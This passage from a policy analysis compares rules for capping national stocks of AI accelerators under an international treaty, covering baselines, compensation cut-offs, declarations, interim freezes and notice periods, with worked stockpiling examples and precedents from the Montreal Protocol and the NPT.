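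Suppose a state has 1 million accelerators today and doubles its holdings each year, so it will have 2 million at the end of the first year and 4 million at the end of the second. If negotiators set its cap at today's count, it may keep 1 million. If they use the average of the next two year-ends, the cap is 3 million:

(2 million + 4 million) ÷ 2 = 3 million

The state gets the higher cap just by growing as planned. If it speeds up and triples its holdings each year, they reach 3 million and then 9 million, and its cap is 6 million.

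A baseline for chip holdings would be easier to raise than the CFC baseline. To raise its CFC baseline by a tonne, a country had to add a tonne in each of three years. An accelerator bought in the first year is still held in the second, so one purchase counts at both year-ends and raises the cap by one accelerator.

The table applies five alternative rules to the same state, assuming that it keeps doubling its holdings whenever it legally can.

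| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline in the past, using today's count | Cap of 1 million |
| Cut-off date for compensation, set at today | No cap, but payment for at most 1 million |
| Declaration of stocks at signing, a year from now | 2 million declared |
| Interim freeze during a year of talks | Still 1 million at signing |
| Short notice of 120 days, starting today | About 1.26 million when the limit takes effect |

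### Objections to the five rules

A past baseline favours countries that are already ahead. Suppose one country has 1 million accelerators and its rival has 5 million, and the rival's stock grows by 50% a year. If both caps equal today's counts, the rival keeps its five-to-one lead for as long as the treaty lasts, so the smaller country would have good reason to refuse. If the caps instead equal the average of the next two year-end counts, the rival's cap is about 9.4 million and the smaller country's is about 3 million. This cuts the lead to roughly three to one, but it allows the two countries a total of 12.4 million chips instead of 6 million.

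Negotiators could offer countries that are behind in AI something in return for accepting a rule that favours the leaders. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and offered other members access to nuclear energy. It has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three built nuclear weapons. Even if most countries accept such a rule, some of those whose participation matters most may not join.

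Gan's model also supports keeping the gap in computing power. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leader will probably find this argument more convincing than the follower will.

A cut-off date for compensation removes only the extra incentive created by the expected payment, so it does little to stop people buying chips that are profitable anyway. Buyers may also expect governments to relax the date, as they did for HCFC factories. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so an owner who bought chips after the date might still have a claim. An international fund could refuse to reimburse governments for such claims, which would give each government a reason to discourage late purchases.

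If a country declares its chip stocks at signing, everything it bought during the talks becomes legitimate. It can also lie, declaring too few chips if it wants a secret reserve or too many if its cap depends on the declaration. Overstatement is easier to catch because inspectors can ask to see the chips. To find undeclared chips, they would need sales records from manufacturers, visits to suspicious sites and help from informants. These methods would find large hidden stocks more reliably than small ones.

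An interim freeze prevents a build-up during negotiations. It also removes the advantage that a country gains in Beccherle and Tirole's model by polluting more before the talks. But governments would have to verify the freeze before they had agreed on how to do so. A country that is ahead could also drag out the talks, since the freeze would preserve its lead.

A freeze on chip deliveries would be easier to check than one on total holdings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory. China's own factories would still need inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists audits of chip factories' inventories as a method, and negotiators could agree on those audits first. They could also make the freeze expire after six months unless both sides renewed it, so that neither could use it as a permanent cap.

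A short notice period limits stockpiling only if buyers don't learn of the plan much earlier. Public negotiation and ratification could take months before the 120 days begin, and buyers would start stockpiling when they first heard of the plan, as Chinese companies did with Samsung's memory chips. In the example, a year of talks would let the state reach 2 million accelerators before the formal notice period began.

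Short notice may also keep states from joining. Some would need time to pass laws, locate their chips and prepare buildings for inspection, and others would want to catch up first. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years, but China and India still refused to join without financial aid.

Negotiators could set an early deadline for ending purchases and a later one for all other requirements. For example, a state could have 30 days to stop buying accelerators and three years to move those it owns into monitored buildings, with a fund paying for the move. The longer period would not raise the state's cap, because inspectors would base it on the number of accelerators the state had on day 30. But it would give the state more time to hide chips, so the largest clusters would still need inspectors from the first day.
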